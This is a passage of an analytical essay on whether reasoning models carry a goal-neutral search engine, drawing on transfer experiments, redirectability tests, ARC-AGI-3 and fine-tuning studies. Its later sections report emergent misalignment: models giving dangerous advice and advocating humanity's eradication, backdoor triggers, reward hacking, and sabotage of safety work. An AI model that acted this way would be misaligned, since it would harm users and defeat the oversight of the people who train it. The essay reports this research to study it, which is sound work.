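| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 3 to 14 billion | +31.3 | +21.8 |
| Mean | | +6.5 | +6.5 |

Hu and colleagues report average increases of 9.56 points in trained domains and 7.98 in others, and describe the first as 16.5% larger. These figures average six comparisons, three of which come from the Absolute Zero Reasoner family (3 against 7 billion parameters, 7 against 14, and 3 against 14). Their conclusion about size depends on the 1.58-point difference between the two averages, which disappears when each model family counts once.

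They test individual models for statistical significance but give no uncertainty for the effect of size. If we treat the four families as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two changes runs from about −24 to +24 points, so the data are compatible with larger models generalising much better or much worse.

Their second metric is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer after training by the odds before it. On average, this ratio was 12.7 times as high in the larger model for trained domains and 7.6 times as high for others. But an ordinary average of ratios gives too much weight to extreme values, since a doubling and a halving average to 1.25 instead of 1. Averaging the logarithms and counting each family once reduces the figures to 2.1 and 1.6. These still slightly favour Hu and colleagues' conclusion, but only because of the Absolute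 Zero Reasoner models.

That family's results are also hard to interpret. Before training, its 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.3% on TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model evidently failed to give readable answers, and much of its apparent transfer came from learning to give them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in the Fino comparison, which is that the smaller model started from Llama and the larger one from Qwen.

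In the remaining two families, the larger model generalised worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit the domains they train on, but that explanation does not fit DeepCoder, whose larger version also lost accuracy in its own domain. The numbers support only their more cautious statement that the models show no clear trend.

Huan and colleagues' transferability index, which divides the relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in mathematics, also shows no steady trend with model size. Three of their models are different sizes of Qwen2.5 trained with the same recipe, SimpleRL. For other reasoning tasks, the index was 93.7 with 1.5 billion parameters, 10.0 with 7 billion and 59.9 with 14 billion. For non-reasoning tasks, it was 104.5, 11.4 and 76.6.

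The same recipe gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model indices of 88.5 and 76.1, far above those of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen and Gemma models also responded differently to the same mathematics training. Differences between model families can therefore easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

### The same training at several sizes

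Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) report the widest controlled comparison of model sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the mathematics problems from Guru, the multi-domain collection described earlier. They used the same algorithm and settings at every size and ran each configuration three times.

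They found that performance on new mathematics problems followed a simple rule. If L is the share of problems that a model with N parameters gets wrong after training on D problems, then

$$\log L=-k(N)\log D+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

Here E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) is the rate of learning, which rises with size towards the limit K_max. One fit to models before instruction training gives K_max = 0.135 and N_0 = 11.5 billion. With these values, ten times as much training data reduces the share of wrong answers by about 1% for the smallest model, 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 24% for the largest. Tan and colleagues found that a rule of the same form fits Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

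Transfer did not follow this pattern. Scores on the programming test HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, barely changed during training at any model size, and the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles. The largest models for which Tan and colleagues report this decline have 14 billion parameters, so their evidence on transfer may not extend to 72 billion.

Even so, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, is 28 times the size of the smallest, with 0.5 billion, and the fitted rate of learning in mathematics rises about 13-fold over that range. Tan and colleagues did not train models on programming or puzzles, so we cannot calculate transfer ratios. But if mathematics training adds almost nothing in other fields, the ratio must be close to zero wherever training on the other field itself would bring a substantial gain. A ratio that stays this low as models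 grow counts against a reasoning engine.

Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The science and puzzle tests had only 200 problems each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and small gains could go unnoticed. The puzzle prompt also asked for a table inside special tags, while the mathematics prompt asked for a boxed answer, so training may have strengthened the habit of boxing answers without harming deduction.

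The results also conflict with the study that introduced Guru, in which mathematics training improved programming and science scores. Tan and colleagues used the same model family and source of problems as that study, so the prompts, the selection of problems or their order probably matter too. For example, Tan and colleagues arranged the problems from easy to hard, and the Guru study found that harder mathematics problems lowered HumanEval scores.

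Yin and colleagues compared mathematics training with chat training and reported transfer ratios for open-ended requests. They used the same recipe on Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and on a Llama model with 3 billion. The last two columns give the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, log-odds | Arena-Hard, log-odds |
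|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The ratio falls on all four measures from 4 to 8 billion parameters, although the drop on the first is negligible. The larger model started with better scores on both tests, so it may have had less to gain from learning to answer and stop. Most of these results come from one training run each, and a doubling in size is too narrow a range to establish a trend. The Llama model's low ratios cannot be attributed to its size, because it comes from another family and had already learned to follow instructions.

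Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, also changed with model size. Mathematics training helped more than chat training on the hard AIME problems at 4 billion parameters, but at 8 billion chat training did better, scoring 15.7% compared with 13.5%. The difference is two problems out of 90, but it casts doubt on the idea that hard mathematics particularly requires mathematics training.

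In the same experiment, mathematics training raised HumanEval programming scores by 24.4 points in the smaller Qwen model, from 58.5% to 82.9%, and by 54.3 points in the larger one, from 32.9% to 87.2%. The larger model gained more mainly because it started much lower, and the two finished close together. Comparing raw gains would therefore overstate how much transfer grows with size.

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model's score was even more misleading on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. The model often wrote the code for a line break as visible characters, which made its programs invalid. Converting those characters into real line breaks raised its score from 9.8% to 43.1%. Without that correction, mathematics training would have appeared to add about 55 points instead of 22.6.

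### Shared procedures and a common capability factor

Another way to look for general machinery in larger models is to trace their answers back to the pretraining data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each document in a sample of the pretraining data influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters.

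For each factual question, the models relied on a mostly different set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For mathematical problems, the same document tended to have a similar influence on different questions of the same type. The influential documents often demonstrated a procedure, such as using a formula or a piece of code, and seldom contained the answer. The models also depended less on any single document when reasoning than when answering factual questions, and this difference was greater in the larger model.

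This is good evidence that models do more than recall solutions, and that larger models draw on a broader base when they reason. But a procedure for finding the slope of a line is a heuristic, and the shared influence Ruis and colleagues emphasise is among questions within one task. An engine should produce shared influence across very different tasks. Abdulsalam and colleagues' later experiments also suggest that procedures in the pretraining data matter, since their small network reliably invented shortcuts only after it had seen chains of steps. Neither study measured whether the transfer ratio rises with model size.

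Another apparent sign of general machinery is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Such a score does not necessarily measure the strength of a reasoning engine, even if it predicts performance in mathematics, programming and science.

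A collection of separate habits can produce the same regularity. Suppose each model either has or lacks each of 100 independent habits, and two benchmarks each use a random 60 of them. The benchmarks will share 36 habits on average, and their scores will have a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made essentially this argument about human intelligence tests in 1916. The common factor should be even stronger in language models, because larger models trained on more data tend to acquire more habits of every kind.

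A common factor also describes differences between finished models, which are usually trained on many fields at once. It does not show how training a model only on mathematics would affect its programming ability. An index score could therefore rise steadily with size while the transfer ratio stayed flat.

### The gap at the largest sizes

Public evidence is scarcest for the models most likely to contain a reasoning engine. Tan and colleagues showed that researchers outside the leading companies can train a 72-billion-parameter model on mathematics. But finding a trend in transfer ratios would require training models of several sizes separately on each field. Yang and colleagues calculated gains for every combination of four training and test domains, but only for one 4-billion-parameter model.

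Leading developers could make these comparisons with much larger models, but as of October 2026, none appears to have published transfer ratios for its largest systems.

Supporters of the engine hypothesis can therefore argue that general machinery appears only in models larger than those in these experiments, and the public results do not rule this out. But supporters who argue this can no longer cite transfer in small models as evidence, and their argument implies that the ratio should start to climb at some size. Unless they say roughly what size, a flat ratio at any size researchers can afford to test will never count against this version of the hypothesis.

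## Giving the model a new objective in words

Transfer between domains can't show that a model's reasoning is goal-neutral, whatever the model's size, because the objective stays the same. A model trained on mathematics and then tested on zebra puzzles still has to find the one correct answer. If we instead change the objective within one domain, the model's domain knowledge still applies, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a poor result. If performance falls anyway, the old objective was probably part of what the model learned. The simplest way to change the objective is to state a new one in the prompt.

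### One game, played to win and then to lose

Redirectability can be measured as performance on the new objective divided by performance on the familiar one, with the same domain, rules and difficulty. Matching the difficulty is the hard part, and a small game shows how to do it.

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile. Normally, whoever takes the last counter wins. To reverse the objective, we tell both players to avoid taking the last counter. The opponent's objective has to change too, because an opponent still trying to take the last counter would help the model avoid it.

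A player who wants the last counter should leave a multiple of four, and a player who wants to avoid it should leave one more than a multiple of four. With six counters, the right move is to take two under the normal objective and one under the reversed objective. The model can't find the new move just by ruling out the old one, because two other moves remain.

Suppose the model moves first, against a perfect opponent, from piles of 5, 6, 9 and 10. A flawless player can take the last counter in all four games. But the same player can avoid it only from 6 and 10, because 5 and 9 are losing positions under the reversed objective. Dividing one success rate by the other would give this player a redirectability of 0.5, although it made no mistakes. We can correct for this by placing each score on a scale from random play to flawless play:

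$$\text{redirectability}=\frac{(s_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{new}})\,/\,(b_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{new}})}{(s_{\text{old}}-r_{\text{old}})\,/\,(b_{\text{old}}-r_{\text{old}})}$$

In the formula, s is the model's success rate, r is the rate for random moves and b is the rate for flawless play. Against an opponent that takes one counter whenever its position is lost, random moves succeed 7.4% of the time under the normal objective and 3.7% under the reversed one. The table applies the formula to a flawless player, a hypothetical model, and a player that has mastered the normal game and keeps leaving multiples of four.

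| Player | Success at taking the last counter | Success at avoiding it | Simple ratio | Redirectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Invented model | 80% | 30% | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Old habit only | 100% | 0% | 0 | −0.08 |

The engine hypothesis predicts a value near 1. A pure habit does slightly worse than random play, because it reliably makes the wrong move.

Comparison with flawless play accounts for how many games a player can win, but not for how hard the right moves are to find. This omission matters little here, because under either objective a player in a winning position has one right move out of three. In chess it could matter a lot, and a search program given the same thinking time for each objective would be a fairer comparison.

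### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran an early version of this kind of test. They took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed the conditions but kept the general procedure the same. They also checked whether the model had understood each change. For addition in base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one. The table shows some results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to think step by step.

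| Task | Alteration | Usual version (%) | Altered version (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out what a program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Complete a set of three cards in the game SET | Numbers must be mixed, not all the same or all different | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

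Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, and after correcting for that, GPT-4 kept only about a tenth of its competence. But that alteration changed the starting position and, like most of the 11, kept the objective the same. The SET alteration comes closest to a new objective, because it keeps the same cards and changes only the definition of a winning set. If a guess among the ten remaining cards succeeds a tenth of the time in both versions, redirectability was (61 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.57.

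GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. If an engine takes the base as an input, its accuracy should not depend on how often people write about that base. But a single worked example raised accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised base 9 to 88.4%, so GPT-4 could evidently carry out most of the altered procedure after seeing it demonstrated. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation coexist, which seems right for that model. They acknowledge that they could not match difficulty exactly, since sums in base 9 tend to have more digits.

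GPT-4 predates reasoning models, so these results reflect pretraining and early instruction training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether long reasoning makes models more flexible. They added conditions to 84 competition mathematics problems so that each had a different solution, and altered well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial. One puzzle about breeding rabbits, which normally leads to the Fibonacci sequence, described the pair as "permanently infertile". A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

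The table gives accuracy on the 34 altered AIME problems and the 80 altered puzzles. In the first four rows, a single model answers with its long reasoning switched off and then on. The last two rows compare a standard model with a separate reasoning model from the same developer.

| Model | AIME, without → with long reasoning (%) | Puzzles, without → with long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 → 29.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
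| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 → 20.8 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 → 46.7 | 73.3 → 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 → 46.1 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6 → 39.7 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 45.8 → 42.5 | 30.2 → 38.4 |

Jang and colleagues present this rigidity as a limitation of models trained by reinforcement learning. But the largest drops come from switching on long reasoning in one set of weights, so the training was the same in both modes. In the last two rows, training does differ, but the drops are within the margins of error, and QwQ-32B improved on the puzzles. The results are stronger evidence that long reasoning can lead a model back to a familiar solution than that reasoning training made it harder to redirect.

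With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% on the original AIME problems, so its simple ratio was 29.6/72.8, or 0.41. The altered problems seem to take less work than the originals for a model that accepts the added condition. When Jang and colleagues cut off the reasoning after 2,000 tokens, accuracy on the originals fell to 28.7%, while accuracy on the altered problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. Difficulty is therefore less likely to explain the low score on the altered problems at full length. The originals are also public, so the model's score on them would be inflated if it had seen their solutions.

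Supporters of the engine hypothesis could reply that the model misunderstood the objective. To test this, Jang and colleagues had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether they reflected the stated conditions. About 77% of Qwen3-32B's responses to the altered AIME problems passed, but only 33% of those reached the right answer. With long reasoning off, 45% of the responses that passed did. Telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors helped somewhat, but it still often returned to the familiar solution. So misunderstanding explains only part of the failure, unless the judge was too generous.

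*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) offers a more precise way to locate such failures when a model's instructions conflict. The reasoning may omit or misstate a relevant instruction, it may get the priority of the instructions wrong, or it may settle on the right instructions and still end in a response that breaks them. If a neutral search is a subroutine of the model, the first two failures could come from the parts that write the problem specification. The third is harder to blame on those parts, because they have already written the specification correctly.

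These scores should not be used to judge 2026 models, which are much stronger. GPT-5.4's success at writing Brainfuck with tools, described earlier, shows how quickly poor results on unfamiliar versions of a task can become outdated. But that experiment changed the programming language and kept the objective the same, so it does not show whether newer models still drop conditions that conflict with a familiar solution.

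### How fully a model pursues the goal it has

A model may also score badly on a new objective because it does not make full use of abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\bar{R}_{\text{model}}-\bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{full}}-\bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

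The first term is the model's average score on the task, and the term marked "random" is the average score of a player that acts at random. The term marked "full" is the highest average score that any player with the model's relevant abilities could reach by using them fully. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing as well as it can.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The model could measure the blocks any number of times. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately it could estimate a single block's height, then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that estimated heights with the same accuracy and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

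With three blocks, the best tower is 16.25 cm high on average and a random one is 15 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16 cm, but its towers average 15.5 cm. It gains 0.5 cm over random out of a possible 1 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs per setting. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

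In another task from the same experiments, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, so the objective changed but the domain did not. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both tasks. This is weak evidence of goal-neutrality, because a model that had learned to serve only one objective should have ranked lower on the other. However, both are ordinary building goals, and the tasks needed different skills. Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models from the evaluation because they often invented the environment's replies, so the result does not show what reasoning training adds.

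Their measure also treats the goal in the prompt as the only relevant one. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep responses short or finish promptly, and such a goal would compete with taking a tenth measurement. The heuristics hypothesis predicts that old objectives will interfere in this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. The agent it tested coped with instrumental goals and with changes to the environment that preserved the difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

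### Objectives that run against a model's expectations

Rohin Shah doubted retargetable search because he thought a new goal would leave the process that proposes plans unchanged. *Searching with Intuition* (Kaashoek, 2025), an MIT graduate thesis, examines a similar problem in language models.

In the thesis, language models performed text optimisation tasks, repeatedly revising a text to raise its score on an objective. The objectives ranged from intuitive to unintuitive.

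Success depended on how intuitive the objective was and how well it matched the model's prior expectations. Suppose a model is asked for the most cheerful hotel review. It already tends to write cheerful reviews, so its revisions will usually raise the score. If the score instead rewards reviews in which every third word contains the letter "k", few of its natural revisions will help. Kaashoek also worked out conditions under which greedy search, which always keeps the best revision so far, is optimal. On that basis, the thesis attributes the models' failures to an inability to find small steps that improve the score, rather than to a poor search strategy. The heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern, because the steps a model proposes come from what it has learned to write.

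But the models could also optimise an objective that nobody had described to them. A stored habit triggered by a request's wording cannot explain that. The models must have adjusted to the objective in some other way, as an engine would, although an undescribed objective may still happen to match a model's expectations.

### Games in which the player must discover the goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives the model much less description of the task. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys, can sometimes click on a cell, and gets no instructions. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to work out from the effects of its actions what each object does and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and at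 least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

The benchmark gives higher scores to models that use fewer actions. On each level, it divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the model took and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. At the release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Both were the highest scores so far.

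The earlier low scores were weak evidence against an engine, because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. A model that loses its earlier reasoning will do badly, however general that reasoning is. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on this harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping the reasoning and condensing old context raised the score.

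Astra's success is better evidence for general machinery than most of the transfer results. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observes that once frontier models work out how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. This fits the design in which search performs well once another part of the network has specified the problem correctly.

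Training on similar games could still account for much of it. The Foundation warns that a developer could generate many lookalike games and train on them. It had already seen signs of this with the older ARC benchmarks, when Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it. The designers kept the private games different from the 25 public ones to make such preparation less useful. They also regarded two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions.

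Narrow methods can still solve some levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing in advance and systematically explored each game's states. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version. Such exploration uses many actions, so it cannot explain how Astra used fewer than people did.

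Specialised strategies also tend to work on some games and fail completely on others. A harness designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's results show no such split. A single complete failure among the 55 semi-private games would have limited its average to 98.2%. If Astra relies on habits from similar games, those habits must cover almost everything the designers devised. That is possible, because the designers used only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and nothing ARC Prize reports about Astra's training rules it out.

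The result is more informative about generality than about goal-neutrality, because each new game changes the mechanics and the goal together, and the goal is always to reach a state the designer counts as a win. To test redirectability, researchers could ask Astra to pursue a different goal in a game it has mastered, such as reaching a losing state in as few actions as possible without using a certain key. The designers already map the reachable states of their games to check for faults. Where the map is complete, a program could use it to find the best possible play for the new goal.

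### Whether following instructions is itself a habit

Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, so a sceptic can object that success on a new objective shows only that this training worked. The objection applies to models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a developer's content policy and a piece of text, then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The policy resembles an objective supplied as an input, since the developer can change it without retraining the model. However, OpenAI trained the model for exactly this job, and most content policies prohibit similar things. A better test would be a policy unlike these, such as one that banned any message mentioning an even number of people.

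The objection confuses adopting an objective with being good at pursuing it. Training can teach a model to adopt whatever goal the prompt states, but adopting the goal of avoiding the last counter does not give the model the ability to choose how many counters to leave. If its skill consisted of habits tied to the old goal, it would adopt the new one and play badly. A trained habit that could turn any objective people can state into competent play would meet the definition of the engine, however the model had acquired it.

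The objection is reasonable when the new objective is familiar. Puzzle books explain how to avoid the last counter as well as how to take it, so a model could have learned both strategies separately. A better test would use an objective that almost nobody has written about, and whose best strategy differs from both the old strategy and its opposite. The objective should also be harmless, since developers train models to resist harmful requests and a refusal would reveal little about the model's competence.

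In the counter game, for example, the winner could be the player who more often leaves a prime number of counters. Multiples of four are never prime, so the old habit of leaving them would score nothing. A program can still calculate the best play by working through every position. An experimenter could generate hundreds of such objectives at random, check with simple questions that the model understands each one, and plot redirectability against how unusual the objective is. The engine hypothesis predicts a nearly level line, while the heuristics hypothesis predicts a decline like the one Wu and colleagues found between common and uncommon number bases.

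To find out what reasoning training contributes, the experimenter would have to run the whole series on the same model before and after that training. Suppose training on mathematics raises the model's score on the normal game by 20 points, on the scale from random to flawless play. A gain of nearly 20 points on the prime-number version would suggest that training had improved a goal-agnostic ability, while a gain of 2 points would suggest that it had mostly strengthened habits that serve the usual objective.

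## Changing the objective by further training

Further training can change a model's objective permanently by altering the weights, while a prompt changes it for one conversation. If reasoning training produces an engine that takes its objective as an input, a little further training should change what the model pursues and leave the rest of the model as it was.

Suppose, for example, that a model has learned to try to take the last counter in the counter game. We then train it briefly to avoid taking the last counter, using only piles of up to 12. If the model has a goal-neutral engine, it should soon avoid the last counter from piles of 30 as well, and remain as good at mathematics and as honest as before. If skills and values are bound together, as in shard theory, training against the old goal should also weaken the skills that served it. The model should then play badly from large piles,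 and its conduct elsewhere might change.

A third possibility is that values are general but separate from competence. A model might have one broad disposition, such as a tendency to act in good faith, that affects its medical advice, programming and conversation. Narrow training that shifted this disposition would change the model's conduct everywhere without affecting its skills.

| | Unrelated conduct stays the same | Unrelated conduct changes |
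|---|---|---|
| **Capability stays the same** | Goals are separate from one another and from competence | Values are general but separate from competence |
| **Capability changes** | Training affected particular skills | Skills and values are bound together, or training did general damage |

If narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely, only capability scores from before and after training can show whether its competence changed too. Stable scores favour the view that competence is separable from conduct. A change in scores favours coupling, but a fall may be partly due to forgetting, which any fine-tuning can cause. If a model trained on bad medical advice loses 6 points in mathematics and one trained on good medical advice loses 5, the change in conduct can explain only 1 point of the loss.

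A model that has learned to give wrong answers may also give them on a mathematics test, which would lower its score even if it could still find the right answers.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads from a small amount of training (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). They generated conversations that called for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require new firmware. The reward favours responses that avoid updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and include a plan for reversing any smaller update.

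These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning data. A baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation but was trained only on ordinary data. On 53 evaluations from outside the training set, including tests of deception, safety and health, the trait-trained model did better on 44 and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for multiple tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues found 30 significant improvements and three significant declines.

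In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It scored 40.0% for not cheating on a test with impossible programming tasks, compared with 13.6% for the baseline. A third run left out health and science, and the model's scores on health evaluations still rose.

In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, the reward mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits significantly improved the model on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations significantly improved none. Prompts mattered more than the reward in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but changing the reward on competition mathematics probably hardly changed the objective. In the robot conversation, a response can be helpful to the director and still be reckless, so the choice of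 reward changes the objective.

The spread of good conduct is evidence against entirely separate goals. Some of it came from caution, since the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But when both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Many of the evaluations also measure some form of honesty, which the training rewarded directly. Across earlier OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated, at about 0.11 on average. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. These models' values therefore seem only partly general.

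Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to steer the models by placing a persona description before health and mental health questions. The table shows average scores on five evaluations, where higher is better.

| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
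| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful personas lowered the trait-trained model's scores much less than the other model's, while the helpful persona raised both models' scores by about 0.09. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this selective persistence. Training evidently affected which objectives the model adopts, but it may not have affected how well the model can pursue a harmful one. The evaluations score the quality of health advice, so a skilful deception and a clumsy mistake both score low.

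### Training on misconduct

Bad conduct can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired with responses that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model behaved badly on prompts unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that include telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity.

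*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later found that models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned responses to between 27% and 35% of prompts from other domains. Some misaligned responses appear even when the training data are harmless. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and, separately, on scatological material, and found that 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent responses, respectively, were misaligned. When they rescored one set of responses with different judges and thresholds, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of 30% is well above this noise, but the noise could explain a rate of 5%.

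Gupta and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues reported little decline in capability on certain standard benchmarks. This favours the view that competence is separable from the objective, but Gupta and colleagues add that few studies of emergent misalignment have tested a broader range of abilities.

*Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) found the same effect in reasoning models. Domingues and colleagues list it among the studies that trained models on incorrect advice, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes its use of backdoors, prompt triggers that set off the misconduct. Neither account gives capability scores from before and after training, so the result shows that reasoning models are susceptible, but not whether their reasoning got worse.

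Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce the effect in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, rewarding either insecure code or inaccurate responses about health, law or car maintenance. Misconduct spread further as training continued, and some chains of thought mentioned a "bad boy persona". The model also became less coherent, so they evaluated the latest version that gave incoherent responses less than 5% of the time. Their main results cover misconduct and coherence, but not skill at mathematics or programming.

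Anthropic's study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), examined reward hacking rather than rewards for bad advice. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models were first trained on factual information about such cheats, then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

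A new skill and new misconduct therefore appeared together, which looks like coupling, although the skill was itself cheating and Jagadeesh and colleagues give no scores for general capability. They do mention that a form of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model to misbehave, could reduce the spread of misconduct. If the model still learned to cheat equally well, the same skill could exist with or without the wider misconduct, which would favour separation.

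The spread also depends on the model's earlier training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already been through reinforcement learning with the beneficial traits, and the other had not had any reinforcement learning. Average health scores fell by 0.26 in the trait-trained model and 0.33 in the other, so both learned much of the misconduct. But on three broader alignment evaluations, average scores fell by 0.10 in the trait-trained model and 0.36 in the other. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Either way, a model can learn one kind of bad conduct without learning most other kinds.

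### Capability before and after

Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest set of before-and-after scores. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and dangerous advice, on prompts from outside the training domain. If r is the share of responses that show a given kind of misconduct, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

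For example, a rise from 10% to 37% is 27 percentage points out of a possible 90, so the shift is 0.3. Capability is the average score on science questions, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. The figures below are averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Misconduct shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
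| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
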